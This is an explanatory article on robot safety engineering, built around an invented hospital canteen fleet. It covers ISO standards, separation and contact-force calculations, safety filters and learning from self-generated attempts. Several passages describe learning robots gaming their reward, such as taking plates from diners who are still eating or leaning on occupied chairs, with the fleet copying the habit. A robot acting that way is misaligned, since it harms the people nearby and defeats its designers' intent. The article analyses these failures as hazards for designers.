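# Guarding robots against undesired effects as their autonomy grows: what designers and researchers are responsible for

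## Why autonomy changes the designer's task

A robot is a machine that moves itself or other things under a program's control and adjusts its movements to what it senses. Robot safety is the branch of engineering that keeps robots from injuring people or doing other damage. It developed around factory machines whose every movement an engineer had programmed in advance. Designers now build robots that work out their own movements, choose intermediate goals and keep learning after delivery. The older safety methods rely on knowledge that the designers of these robots do not have.

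The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot in its robotics vocabulary as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) report that the field has no agreed definition of a robot, but they stay close to ISO's, which excludes chatbots because they have no body and 3D printers because they take no account of their surroundings. They also note that having a body makes a machine harder to get rid of. A user can uninstall an app, but a robot still takes up space after someone switches it off. They place responsibility for the robot with people, not with the machine, though some philosophers see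 a responsibility gap where nobody could foresee or control what a learning machine did.

For safety, the useful measure of autonomy is how much the robot decides without a person: how to do a set task, which sub-goals to pursue, and what to learn. In an invented example, a hospital runs 20 robots in its canteen. Each has one arm on a wheeled base, a type that ISO's draft revised vocabulary (2025) calls a mobile manipulator. The robots drive at up to 1 m/s, carry trays and crockery from the tables to the kitchen hatch, and learn from experience. They share the canteen with patients on crutches, staff with twenty minutes for lunch, and visitors' children.

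### Four levels of autonomy

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) distinguish levels of autonomy by how far a robot's decisions reach.

The lowest level consists of machines that run fixed sequences, which they call automated and do not count as autonomous. A canteen robot like this would drive one marked route and close its gripper at the same points every time. It might react to a sensor, but only by a rule that an engineer wrote. Its designer can list every position the arm will take, but can't be sure what the people nearby will do or which part will break.

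One level up, the designer sets the task and the robot finds a way to do it, so the designer can no longer list the robot's motions. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, receives a numerical signal that the developer has chosen, and adjusts its policy, or rule for picking actions, to earn as much of the signal as possible. The signal is only a stand-in for the task. If the canteen robot earns a point for each plate it delivers, a high-scoring policy may well include taking plates from diners who have put down their forks to talk.

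A robot that chooses its own sub-goals decides how to break up a task. Before clearing a table, it may push the chairs aside, fetch a trolley, or collect all the glasses in the room. The designer supplies general rules of thumb, which shape the form of the behaviour but do not determine its content. The designer can therefore no longer list the intermediate tasks either. An engineer who analysed the dangers of clearing tables would have no reason to analyse the dangers of moving chairs.

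In open-ended learning, a robot generates its own goals and skills instead of practising a fixed task. Internal signals such as novelty, surprise or improvement in its own competence drive this learning. Between meals, a canteen robot built this way could practise on whatever it found, such as drawers, taps or the ward door handle. The designer cannot list the skills it will learn, and the robot can still use them while serving lunch.

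Van Lier and colleagues concede that this last level is far from what industry asks of robots, most of which have a purpose that limits where they work and for whom. They still expect open-ended techniques to spread, because these techniques help where people describe tasks loosely or the surroundings keep changing. They also distinguish uncertainties from unknowns. An engineer can look up how often a type of sensor fails, but no record exists for a skill that no robot has yet learned, and simulating it does not help much if nobody can estimate how likely the scenario is. This is somewhat too pessimistic for the canteen, where an observer could count most of what diners do in a month, so the argument is stronger for the robot's learning than for its surroundings.

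### Hazard, risk and undesired effect

The basic terms come from machinery safety. ISO (2010), the general design standard still in force, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a hot pan in the gripper. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures, and the standard distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user has added others.

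ISO (2025) circulated a draft revision of that standard in October 2025. National bodies voted it down, according to the Italian technical publisher Certifico, and ISO (2026) has since issued another draft, with comments due by 14 September 2026. The rejected draft is still a good guide to how machinery engineers think. It breaks the probability of harm into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. All three look unfavourable in a canteen. People are present for the whole working day, a patient on crutches cannot jump aside, and ISO names visitors and children as people likely to have very little awareness of a machine's hazards.

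Rare undesired behaviours occur more often as more robots are deployed. If each robot in a fleet of 20 clears 200 tables a day, the fleet clears 4,000, and a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 clearings will occur about every 25 days. With a single robot, it would take well over a year to appear.

ISO's definition of harm covers only the human body, and its standard excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. The wider term "undesired effect" covers any harm or unwanted outcome of a robot's behaviour, to people, property, privacy or the robot itself, whether or not anything is broken. Examples include a robot smashing a hearing aid or recording two patients discussing a diagnosis.

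Undesired effects have three kinds of cause, and the remedy depends largely on the cause. The first is a fault, such as a worn brake that lets the robot roll into a chair. The second is a correct action in the wrong context, as when the robot removes a small paper cup, as its designers intended, but the cup holds someone's tablets. The third is a learned behaviour that nobody specified. For example, the robot learns that it can clear tables faster by leaning on the chairs, and then leans on one where someone is sitting.

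Machinery standards were written for failures such as a worn brake. In the 2025 draft, ISO added "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" to the reasons why a machine might malfunction, alongside damaged floors and power disturbances. But the same draft defines a malfunction as a failure to perform an intended function. The robot that leans on chairs and the one that takes the tablets both perform their functions very well, so an engineer who looks only for malfunctions could miss both problems.

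An attacker can cause any of these effects on purpose. In the draft, ISO holds that a security breach creates no new hazards and should count as another trigger for existing ones.

### Remove the hazard, guard against it, warn about it

Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to design the hazard out, by making a robot's arm lighter or slower or rounding off an edge. Where that isn't feasible or isn't enough, they add safeguards, such as fences and sensors that stop the machine. They then describe any remaining risk to the user in warnings and instructions. ISO (2003) explained this order in a forerunner of the present standard: measures built into the machine tend to keep working, while even good safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions.

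Fences and fixed programs made it easy to protect people from robots. For example, a welding arm bolted to a factory floor follows a path fixed by its program, so an engineer can work out the whole volume that the arm and its tool sweep through and put a fence outside it. When somebody opens the gate, a switch immediately puts the arm into a safe state, a condition it can hold without causing harm. People are almost never exposed to the arm while it operates, so its weight and speed matter much less. Only a small group of trained people reads the warnings.

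None of this carries over well to the canteen. The robots work where people eat, so no fence can separate them. Warnings do little for visitors who will never read the instruction handbook. Even the sensors that stop the robot depend on staff not defeating them. In the 2025 draft, ISO tells designers to consider the incentive to defeat a protective measure that slows work down, and kitchen staff have that incentive during the lunch rush.

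Designing the hazard out still works up to a point. A cap on speed or force has a large advantage, since it applies no matter what the robot has learned. But an arm too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to lift a loaded tray, and the danger may come from what the robot is carrying, such as a steak knife or a pot of coffee.

Autonomy also creates a deeper problem for the design procedure itself. An engineer first fixes the limits of the machine and its use, then identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and finally reduces them. The engineer cannot guard against a hazard that nobody has identified, and autonomy increases the number of unidentified behaviours.

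One answer is to specify limits instead of behaviours. ISO (2021) took this approach in a technical report on machine learning in machinery, which covers applications "designed to act within specific limits". Van Lier and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing robots with animals. People live safely beside horses without predicting each movement, because a horse's body, training and field restrict what it can do. A robot can be restricted by an operating envelope, which is the set of places, tasks, speeds and conditions in which it is permitted to act. For example, the designer of a canteen robot makes sure that it cannot leave the canteen, exceed 1 m/s or pick up a knife, rather than trying to predict everything it will do.

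Setting physical limits is the right place to start, but it doesn't prevent harm that a robot can do within those limits. The robot that carries off a patient's tablets moves slowly and gently and stays in the canteen, so it breaks no physical limit.

### From fences to foundation models

Designers now combine methods developed over roughly three decades. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods into stages by the kind of robot that made each one necessary.

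Industrial robots gave rise to functional safety, which prevents harm from random hardware failures and software errors. Engineers analyse the hazards, identify the safety functions (the parts of the machine whose failure would raise the risk of injury) and grade each by how reliably it must work. Collaborative robots came later and share a workspace with people, so some contact became part of normal operation. Physical safety deals with how hard that contact may be. Researchers measured what the human body tolerates, and ISO turned such limits into tables of force and pressure.

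Behavioural safety is the most recent stage and the least covered by written standards. It concerns harm caused by the machine's own decisions when every component is working. The problem first arose with self-driving cars. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks, have brought it to robots with arms. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, so an engineer can't tell from the code how the robot will approach a table where people are sitting.

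Feng and colleagues stress that each stage adds to the earlier ones rather than replacing them. The canteen robots therefore need working brakes, an arm that yields on contact, and a way to tell a finished lunch from an unfinished one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, make a related claim that each capability added to a robot brings new ways for it to fail. They base this on a classification of published work, most of it about deliberate attacks. The classification is good evidence that the kinds of failure multiply, but it doesn't show how often any of them happens.

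### What could go wrong in the canteen

Different undesired effects call for different protections, and several of the cases below need more than one.

| What could go wrong | Cause | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| The arm swings into a diner who leans back | Fault, or a path the robot chose | Limits on force, speed and distance |
| The robot learns to lean on chairs to clear tables faster | Learned behaviour nobody specified | Limits on what it may learn unsupervised |
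| A child tells the robot to bring the coffee pot, and it does | Correct action in the wrong context | Checks on instructions |
| A camera fails while the robot is carrying hot soup through a doorway | Fault | Safe stopping and human supervision |
| An intruder sends commands to the fleet or copies footage of patients | Deliberate attack | Security |
| An update that worked in the laboratory makes all 20 robots take away tablets | Wrong context, repeated across the fleet | Testing before release |

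Protective measures can conflict with each other. ISO's 2025 draft requires designers to check whether each measure they add has created a hazard or increased another risk. For example, a robot that freezes whenever someone comes within a metre will seldom hit anybody, but it will spend much of lunchtime standing in the aisle, where a nurse with a wheelchair has to get past it. Van Lier and colleagues hold that no set of measures will fully align a learning robot with what people want, and that designers therefore have to decide which remaining failures are acceptable.

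## Limits on force, speed and distance

Physical limits restrict how hard a robot can hit people, how fast it can move and how close it can come to them. They should work independently of the software that plans the robot's actions, so that an error in planning cannot disable them. The simplest are mechanical and need no sensors. Others depend on measuring where people are and predicting how quickly the robot can stop, which lets the robot work faster but creates more ways for the limits to fail.

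### Light arms and rated safety functions

Some protections are built into a robot's hardware, so software updates can't undo them. A light arm carries less energy than a heavy one at the same speed, so it does less damage when it hits someone. Yielding joints spread the blow over a longer time, and padding spreads it over more skin.

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) reissued in two parts. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer delivers it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the task program and the objects the robot handles. In Part 2, ISO (2025) notes that similar applications can carry very different risks, such as handling a small hot metal bolt and handling a large box of paper tissues. The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can verify only a whole application, not a robot by itself,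 as safe to share with people.

This standard doesn't cover the canteen robots. ISO wrote it for workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people admitted are working adults. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) lists healthcare robots and service robots for the public among the standard's exclusions. A canteen designer can borrow the standard's methods, but can't cite it as proof that those methods are enough to protect a patient on crutches.

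Where construction alone doesn't reduce the risk enough, the standard relies on safety functions. A typical one is a speed monitor, which measures how fast the joints turn and stops the robot if they exceed a fixed limit. If a learned policy requests 3 m/s, the monitor stops the arm whether the request came from an error or from training that rewarded fast movement. Part 1 also has clauses on limiting the stopping time and stopping distance, confining the arm to a set volume, and monitoring a robot that should be standing still.

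The standard also sets how reliable these functions must be. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2011 edition set one general requirement for all robots, performance level d. The 2025 edition keeps that level for most robots, called Class II, and requires only level b for Class I. A Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 0.25 m/s. The canteen robots move faster than that, which alone would put them in Class II.

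Level d means less than one dangerous failure of the function per million hours of operation, while level b allows up to one per 100,000 hours. If the 20 canteen robots each run eight hours a day, the fleet accumulates 58,400 hours a year. The hospital can then expect a given safety function to fail dangerously across the fleet less than once in 17 years at level d, but up to about once every 20 months at level b.

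These ratings describe how rarely the function fails, not whether the engineer chose a sensible limit. If a monitor's limit is set to 2 m/s, the robot can hit a person at 2 m/s even when the monitor works correctly.

### What a fence misses

Fences protect people only if nobody needs to be inside while the robot runs. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, repeats a case summary from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor. The worker then told the operator to restart the equipment, to watch the robots move and confirm that the problem was gone. Three robots ran two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's pod. The robot came down, struck the worker's head and pushed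 it onto a jig. A probe on the jig pierced the skull, and the worker died.

The summary describes no malfunction. It also doesn't mention fences, gate switches or whether anyone had bypassed them, so readers can't tell from it which safeguard was missing or failed. The worker's job was to watch the machine run, which gave them a practical reason to be near moving robots and made it hard to keep people separate from the machine. The operator restarted the robots at the worker's request.

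A safeguard can also work at first and then lose its effect. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a notice on a safety trade site, describes the death of an 18-year-old on 2 December 2024. He went into a robot enclosure to service a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. A coworker who didn't know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and apparently nothing confirmed that he had come out.

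OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 incidents between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine were fatal, though OSHA attributes one of those deaths to natural causes. One injury was a leg broken during a sensor adjustment. The list gives no accident rate because it doesn't include the number of robots in use, and its one-line descriptions seldom show what the guards did.

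ISO's 2025 standard has clauses on people trapped inside a guarded space and on unexpected restarts. Both refine protection that relies on a fence. The canteen robots have no fence, so they must respond to where people are.

### How far away a moving robot must stay

Speed and separation monitoring limits a robot's speed according to its distance from the nearest person. The robot must always be far enough away to stop before contact. ISO first set out the calculation in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people, and has since moved it into a binding annex of ISO 10218.

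The required distance S is a sum:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the same terms for a small robot arm. Suppose a person in the canteen walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot drives towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake.

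| Term | What it stands for | Canteen value |
|---|---|---|
| v_h × (T_r + T_s) | Ground the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| v_r × T_r | Ground the robot covers before its brakes act | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| B | Braking distance, at a steady deceleration | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m |
| C + Z | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, plus errors in locating the person and the robot | 0.20 m |
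| S | Required separation | 1.09 m |

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of the total distance. Slowing the robot still reduces it considerably, mainly because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops. At 0.5 m/s with the same brakes, the robot stops in half the time and the required distance drops to about 0.69 m.

The required separation distance depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the speeds in ISO 13855, a standard on positioning safeguards, which sets 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes a walking speed of only 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. With a robot speed of 0.3 m/s and the paper's other values, the distance is about 0.35 m. A walking speed of 1.6 m/s would increase it to 0.53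 m, but neither distance allows for a child running across the canteen.

Engineers can also reverse the calculation to find the robot's maximum speed at a given distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. With the canteen values, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s from 1.09 m away and about 0.38 m/s from 0.60 m. It must have stopped by the time it is 0.36 m away.

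Many installations use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at its normal speed when both are clear and stops when someone enters the inner one. When someone is only in the outer field, the robot's speed falls linearly as they get closer. If a canteen engineer set the two boundaries at 0.36 m and 1.09 m, this reduced speed would always be lower than the full formula permits. The robot's work would take slightly longer, with no loss of safety.

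A safe distance is harder to calculate for a humanoid because its stopping time varies with its gait and balance, and because it can walk towards the boundary meant to protect people. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore restricts the robot's route and speed, and presents the safe distance as a worst-case estimate from measured stops, without claiming certification.

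### How hard a robot may touch someone

A robot that has to stay 1.09 m away from people can't clear a table while they are sitting at it. Power and force limiting instead allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that contact stays below a pain threshold.

In the definitions that Certifico reproduces, ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes transient contact, where the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, where the robot can clamp it against something. A hand clamped between the gripper and a table is the typical case in a canteen. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the specification allows at least twice as much force in a transient contact as in a quasi-static one, and that it assumes a transient contact lasts less than half a second.

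They derive the speed limit from a model with two masses and a spring. A robot with effective mass m_R, meaning the mass that takes part in the impact, hits a body part with mass m_H that is standing still. The tissue between them behaves like a spring with stiffness k. It compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which follows from the conservation of momentum. At that moment, kinetic energy of ½ × m × v² has gone into the spring, where v is the speed of impact and m is the reduced mass:

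m = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

A spring pressed with force F stores an energy of F² / 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force at or below F:

v = F / √(k × m)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the specification's chest values as a force limit of 140 N for quasi-static contact, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. The force limit for transient contact is twice as high, at 280 N. If the robot's effective mass is 20 kg, the reduced mass is 13.3 kg and the speed limit is about 0.48 m/s. A collision at that speed would compress the chest by 11 mm. At the canteen robots' top speed of 1.0 m/s, the force in the same model would be 577 N, about twice the limit.

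The 20 kg is the robot's effective mass, not the weight of its arm. According to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), the specification lets engineers calculate this as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. An arm with 36 kg of moving parts that carries a 2 kg tray counts as 20 kg. If the moving parts weigh 20 kg and the gripper is empty, the effective mass is 10 kg and the limit rises to 0.63 m/s. Light construction therefore makes a robot safer and allows it to work faster.

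Softer parts of the body can tolerate faster impacts even where they tolerate less force. The abdomen has a quasi-static contact limit of only 110 N, but its stiffness is 10 N/mm, so the 20 kg robot may touch it at up to 0.60 m/s. The designer has to use the lowest limit among the body parts the robot could plausibly hit, which vary depending on whether people are sitting, standing or bending down.

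The formula can also be applied to the wheeled base, although ISO derived it for arms. For contact with a person who is free to move, the reduced mass approaches the person's 40 kg as the robot gets heavier, and the speed limit falls toward 0.28 m/s. In this model, a robot of any weight moving at 0.28 m/s or slower stays within the limit for free contact with the chest. If the person's back is against a wall, the chest can't recoil, so the formula uses the robot's whole effective mass and the speed limit keeps falling as the robot gets heavier.

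The specification is also least clear about fast impacts on a trapped body part. Such an impact is brief, like transient contact, but the person can't move away, as in quasi-static contact. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) shows four ways to read the rules for this case. If the engineer treats the chest as unable to recoil and keeps the 280 N limit, the permitted speed for the 20 kg arm is 0.40 m/s. With the 140 N limit it is 0.20 m/s, well under half the speed permitted for free contact.

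Zanella and colleagues trace the limits to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The study tested only slow pressure, and ISO scaled up the results to obtain the transient limits. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance, describes later studies that exposed more than 100 people to pendulum impacts and pinching. Researchers could calculate limits for both kinds of contact from these data, but they also had to determine new stiffness values for the body model. Given the scaling and the need for new stiffness values, the figure of 0.48 m/s for the chest is only approximate.

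Some roboticists consider the limits far too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the speed limit severely conservative, partly because it is based on the assumption that the robot and the body part move on together after impact, and partly because the half-the-mass rule usually overestimates the arm's effective mass. It proposes limiting the energy transferred instead of the speed. This may well be right for a healthy factory worker who is free to step back, but in a hospital canteen the designer shouldn't use the safety margin to make the robot faster. None of the test subjects was a child or a patient recovering from chest surgery, and nobody knows how much of the margin such people need.

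### Filters that check each command

A fixed speed cap has to be low enough for the most dangerous situation the robot will face, so it slows the robot even in an empty room. A safety filter instead checks each command just before the motors execute it, passes the command if it is safe, and changes or blocks it otherwise. If the filter is sound, designers can use any planner, however complicated or unreliable.

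One design pairs the untrusted planner with a simple backup controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly. On the canteen robot, the backup might only brake. At every step, a monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the robot to a safe state after the planner's next command. If not, the backup takes over at once.

For example, suppose a robot is driving at 1.0 m/s towards a parked trolley and needs 0.25 m to react and brake to a stop. A monitor checks its commands every 0.1 s, and the check does not depend on why the planner issued them. At 0.40 m from the trolley, another 0.1 s at full speed would leave 0.30 m, which is enough room to stop, so the monitor allows the command. At 0.30 m, the next command would leave only 0.20 m, so the backup brakes immediately and the robot stops 5 cm short.

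This only works if the backup leads to safety. Braking is a good backup for a robot on wheels, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall over if it stops.

Reachability analysis finds the dangerous states in advance. The engineer starts with every state that counts as a collision and works backwards in time. A state is added to the dangerous set if no command can keep the robot out of the set, given the worst that people nearby might do. When the set stops growing, every state outside it is safe, as long as the filter intervenes at the boundary. If a robot approaching a wall can brake at 3.3 m/s², the boundary is 15 cm from the wall at 1.0 m/s and about 4 cm at 0.5 m/s.

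The analysis needs much more computation as the number of quantities grows. If the computer divides each quantity into 50 steps, the wall example, with only distance and speed, has 2,500 states to check. An arm with seven joints has 14 quantities, a position and a speed for each joint, which makes about 6 × 10²³ states. Engineers therefore simplify the model or approximate the answer.

The engineer must also decide what counts as a failure. A person who walks at 1.6 m/s can eventually catch a robot that drives at 1.0 m/s, so if every contact is a failure, the robot is never safe in a room with people. Zanella and colleagues raise the same problem by asking what a stationary robot could do about someone who runs into it. It is more useful to count contact as a failure only if the robot is still moving too fast when it happens.

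### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids most of the advance computation. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then enforces a condition on how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

The constant a sets how cautious the filter is. Far from the edge, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. As h shrinks, it has to fall more slowly, so it never crosses zero if the robot meets the condition at every moment. When the planner's command would break the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it.

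Suppose the canteen robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people, so that h is the distance minus 0.5 m, and a is 1 per second. At a distance of 1.2 m, h is 0.7 m, and the distance may shrink at up to 0.7 m/s. If the person is standing still, the robot may approach at that speed. If it keeps moving at the limit as the limit falls, one second later it is about 0.76 m away and moving at 0.26 m/s.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the distance shrinks too fast even when the robot stands still, so the robot must retreat at 0.9 m/s to meet the condition. A robot with a wall behind it can't do that, so no command satisfies the filter and the guarantee no longer holds. The robot could stand still and meet the condition only if the person were at least 2.1 m away, which seldom happens in a canteen at noon. A robot that backs away from one diner at 0.9 m/s may also run into another.

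This simple version also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real robot needs a barrier that accounts for braking. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) built one by predicting the smallest distance between robot and person if the robot started an emergency stop immediately. Their prediction includes the person's current acceleration, whereas the usual separation calculation assumes a constant walking speed. The barrier is the predicted minimum distance minus a 0.25 m safety margin.

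Engineers can also train a neural network to approximate a barrier or a dangerous set that is too large to compute. The network learns from examples of safe and unsafe situations, usually simulated, and can then quickly assess any state of the robot. It can be wrong in situations unlike those examples, which are the ones where the robot most needs it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that real-world data rarely contain catastrophic failures, so training covers the worst cases least. They argue for keeping the filter separate from the foundation model that plans the robot's actions, so that engineers can check and update it independently. A learned filter still makes sense as an early layer that keeps the robot away from danger, with a rated stopping function as backup.

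### A filter on a real arm

Parma and colleagues compared their barrier with ordinary separation monitoring on a UR10e, an industrial arm mounted on the ceiling. In simulation, the arm repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours) while recorded human movements played back around it.

| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached | Average speed, as a share of normal |
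|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary separation monitoring | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Barrier, held close to the path | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

Ordinary monitoring stopped the arm so often that it finished about one lap every six minutes. With the barrier and no other restriction, the arm worked about 24 times as fast, but it dodged people so widely that it missed more than a third of its target points and swung into the operator's own workspace. The third controller kept the arm near its planned path and let it slow down, and the arm missed about 7% of the points. These results make a strong case against crude monitoring on grounds of productivity. They are weaker evidence of how people and the robot would work together, because the people were recorded and couldn't react when the arm swerved.

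The hardware test, which tracked a person live, is more informative about safety. When the person moved quickly towards the robot, the barrier value sometimes fell below zero. In some of these moments the arm was already backing away, but in others it was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues explain that the barrier value fell faster than they had predicted from their estimate of the person's motion, and that the arm's limited acceleration kept it from reversing at once. It was braking or starting to evade, and usually moved away soon afterwards. They suggest a larger safety margin.

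Parma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". The guarantee holds for the model, in which the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop and the robot can always find a permitted command. In the test, a real person broke those assumptions. The paper doesn't report how often the barrier went negative or by how much, so a hospital couldn't use the result to estimate its risk.

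The computer also had to calculate a new command 500 times a second, and it failed to find one in time in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour. When this happens, the arm repeats its previous command for one cycle, which lasts 2 milliseconds. A single failure is harmless, but several in a row would matter.

The arm in these tests followed a programmed path, and a learned controller may be harder to correct. If the filter keeps pushing the canteen robot away from a cup it is reaching for, the robot can end up in positions that never occurred in its training, and its next command may be worse than the last. It might also hover safely in front of the diner for several minutes without finishing its task. To evaluate a filter on such a robot, an engineer needs to count both violations and unfinished tasks, with the filter on and off. Parma and colleagues' experiment can't provide those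 counts for a robot with a learned controller.

### Wrong measurements and wrong models

All distance-based protection depends on knowing where people are. If the sensor reads 1.2 m for a person who is actually 0.9 m away, the simple barrier permits an approach at 0.7 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. If the sensor misses the person, the barrier doesn't restrict the robot.

Factories usually reduce this problem with laser scanners, which respond to anything in their field, whether a person or a bucket. Cameras with neural networks can tell the two apart, which avoids many needless stops. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses such networks to locate people and speeds the robot up when every part of their bodies is far enough away. If the networks miss someone, the robot speeds up. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 points on the body by camera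 and sensibly double-checked the person's position with a radar-camera sensor. Designers should also test specifically for people who don't look much like a standing factory worker, such as a patient in a wheelchair with a blanket over the legs.

The robot's own behaviour also drifts. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) names heat, payload, surface condition, wear and dirty sensors as causes. In its worked example, the required separation starts at about 1.90 m. It rises to about 2.86 m when the reaction time grows by 0.06 s, braking deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s², and the allowance for sensing errors goes up by 0.10 m. The weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of the increase. A robot that still keeps 2.0 m away, which was enough at first, is then 0.86 m too close.

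Something similar could happen in the canteen whenever staff mop the floor. If the wet surface doubles the braking time from 0.3 s to 0.6 s, the required distance rises from 1.09 m to 1.72 m. A robot that still keeps 1.09 m is then too close, even though its sensors, software and formula all work correctly. The robot can measure its braking as it operates and increase its distance when braking takes longer, or the designer can assume a wet floor from the start and accept slower service.

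Larger margins protect against all these errors, but they quickly make the robot useless. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot could satisfy the standards by staying switched off. Excess caution also gives kitchen staff more reason to bypass the sensors, which removes the margin entirely. A slower robot with a small margin is often the better choice, since lower speed reduces both the distance it needs and the harm it does if the distance calculation is wrong.

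### The knife in the gripper

Some harms don't depend much on speed. The contact limits assume a reasonably blunt robot. ISO/TS 15066 uses force limits for blunt surfaces and pressure limits for semi-sharp ones (DGUV, 2019), but a steak knife is much sharper than either. A force of 10 N, roughly the weight of a litre of water, is less than a tenth of the slow-contact limit for the chest. On a knife tip with an area of one square millimetre, it produces the same pressure as 1,000 N on a square centimetre. The arm can therefore stab someone without triggering any force or speed monitor.

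A designer can treat the knife as part of the moving robot and increase the required distance, or prohibit the robot from picking up knives. Both measures require the robot to recognise knives, and it might not detect one under a napkin on a tray. A gripper that can only hold trays is more reliable because it removes the hazard without any recognition, but staff then have to pick up loose cutlery themselves.

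Kim and colleagues use handing over a knife as an example of a danger that physical filters can't assess. An engineer defines such a filter's unsafe set in advance, but the danger of a handover depends on who is receiving the knife, which way the blade points and whether the person has seen it. The engineer could add a rule about blade direction, but hot coffee would need another rule, and tidying a walking stick away from its owner's chair would need a third.

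## Limits on what a robot may learn on its own

Physical limits don't stop a robot from learning harmful habits, so designers also limit what and where it may practise and which results it may keep. Independent learning is now a normal part of robot development. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a literature survey, lists robots' unsupervised attempts among the sources of training data, along with human demonstrations and simulation.

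### How a robot learns from its own attempts

The basic method is trial and error on a reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, gave their robots a reward of 1 when an attempt succeeded and 0 when it didn't. From many attempts, the software estimates the value of each action, meaning roughly how likely it is to end in success. It then shifts the policy towards valuable actions, aiming at this target:

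new probability ∝ original probability × exp(Q / λ)

Q is the action's estimated value, and a larger λ makes the shift smaller. Suppose a canteen robot at first leans on a chair in one of every 1,000 attempts to reach across a table. Leaning lets it deliver more plates, so its value exceeds that of the alternatives by 7 × λ. The rule then multiplies the relative probability of leaning by about 1,100, and the robot leans on chairs in just over half of its attempts. The reward contained nothing about chairs, so it neither directly rewarded leaning nor discouraged it.

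The same rule restrains the robot, since an action that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. But a neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so the rule slows the drift towards new behaviour without preventing it.

A robot can also learn by copying its own successes. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the software trains a policy shared by the fleet only on actions from the successes. It takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before a failure, finds similar moments in successful attempts, and trains on those more often. The weakness is that one label covers a whole attempt. If a canteen robot leans on a chair and still delivers every plate, a busy operator will probably mark a success, and the whole fleet will learn to copy the leaning.

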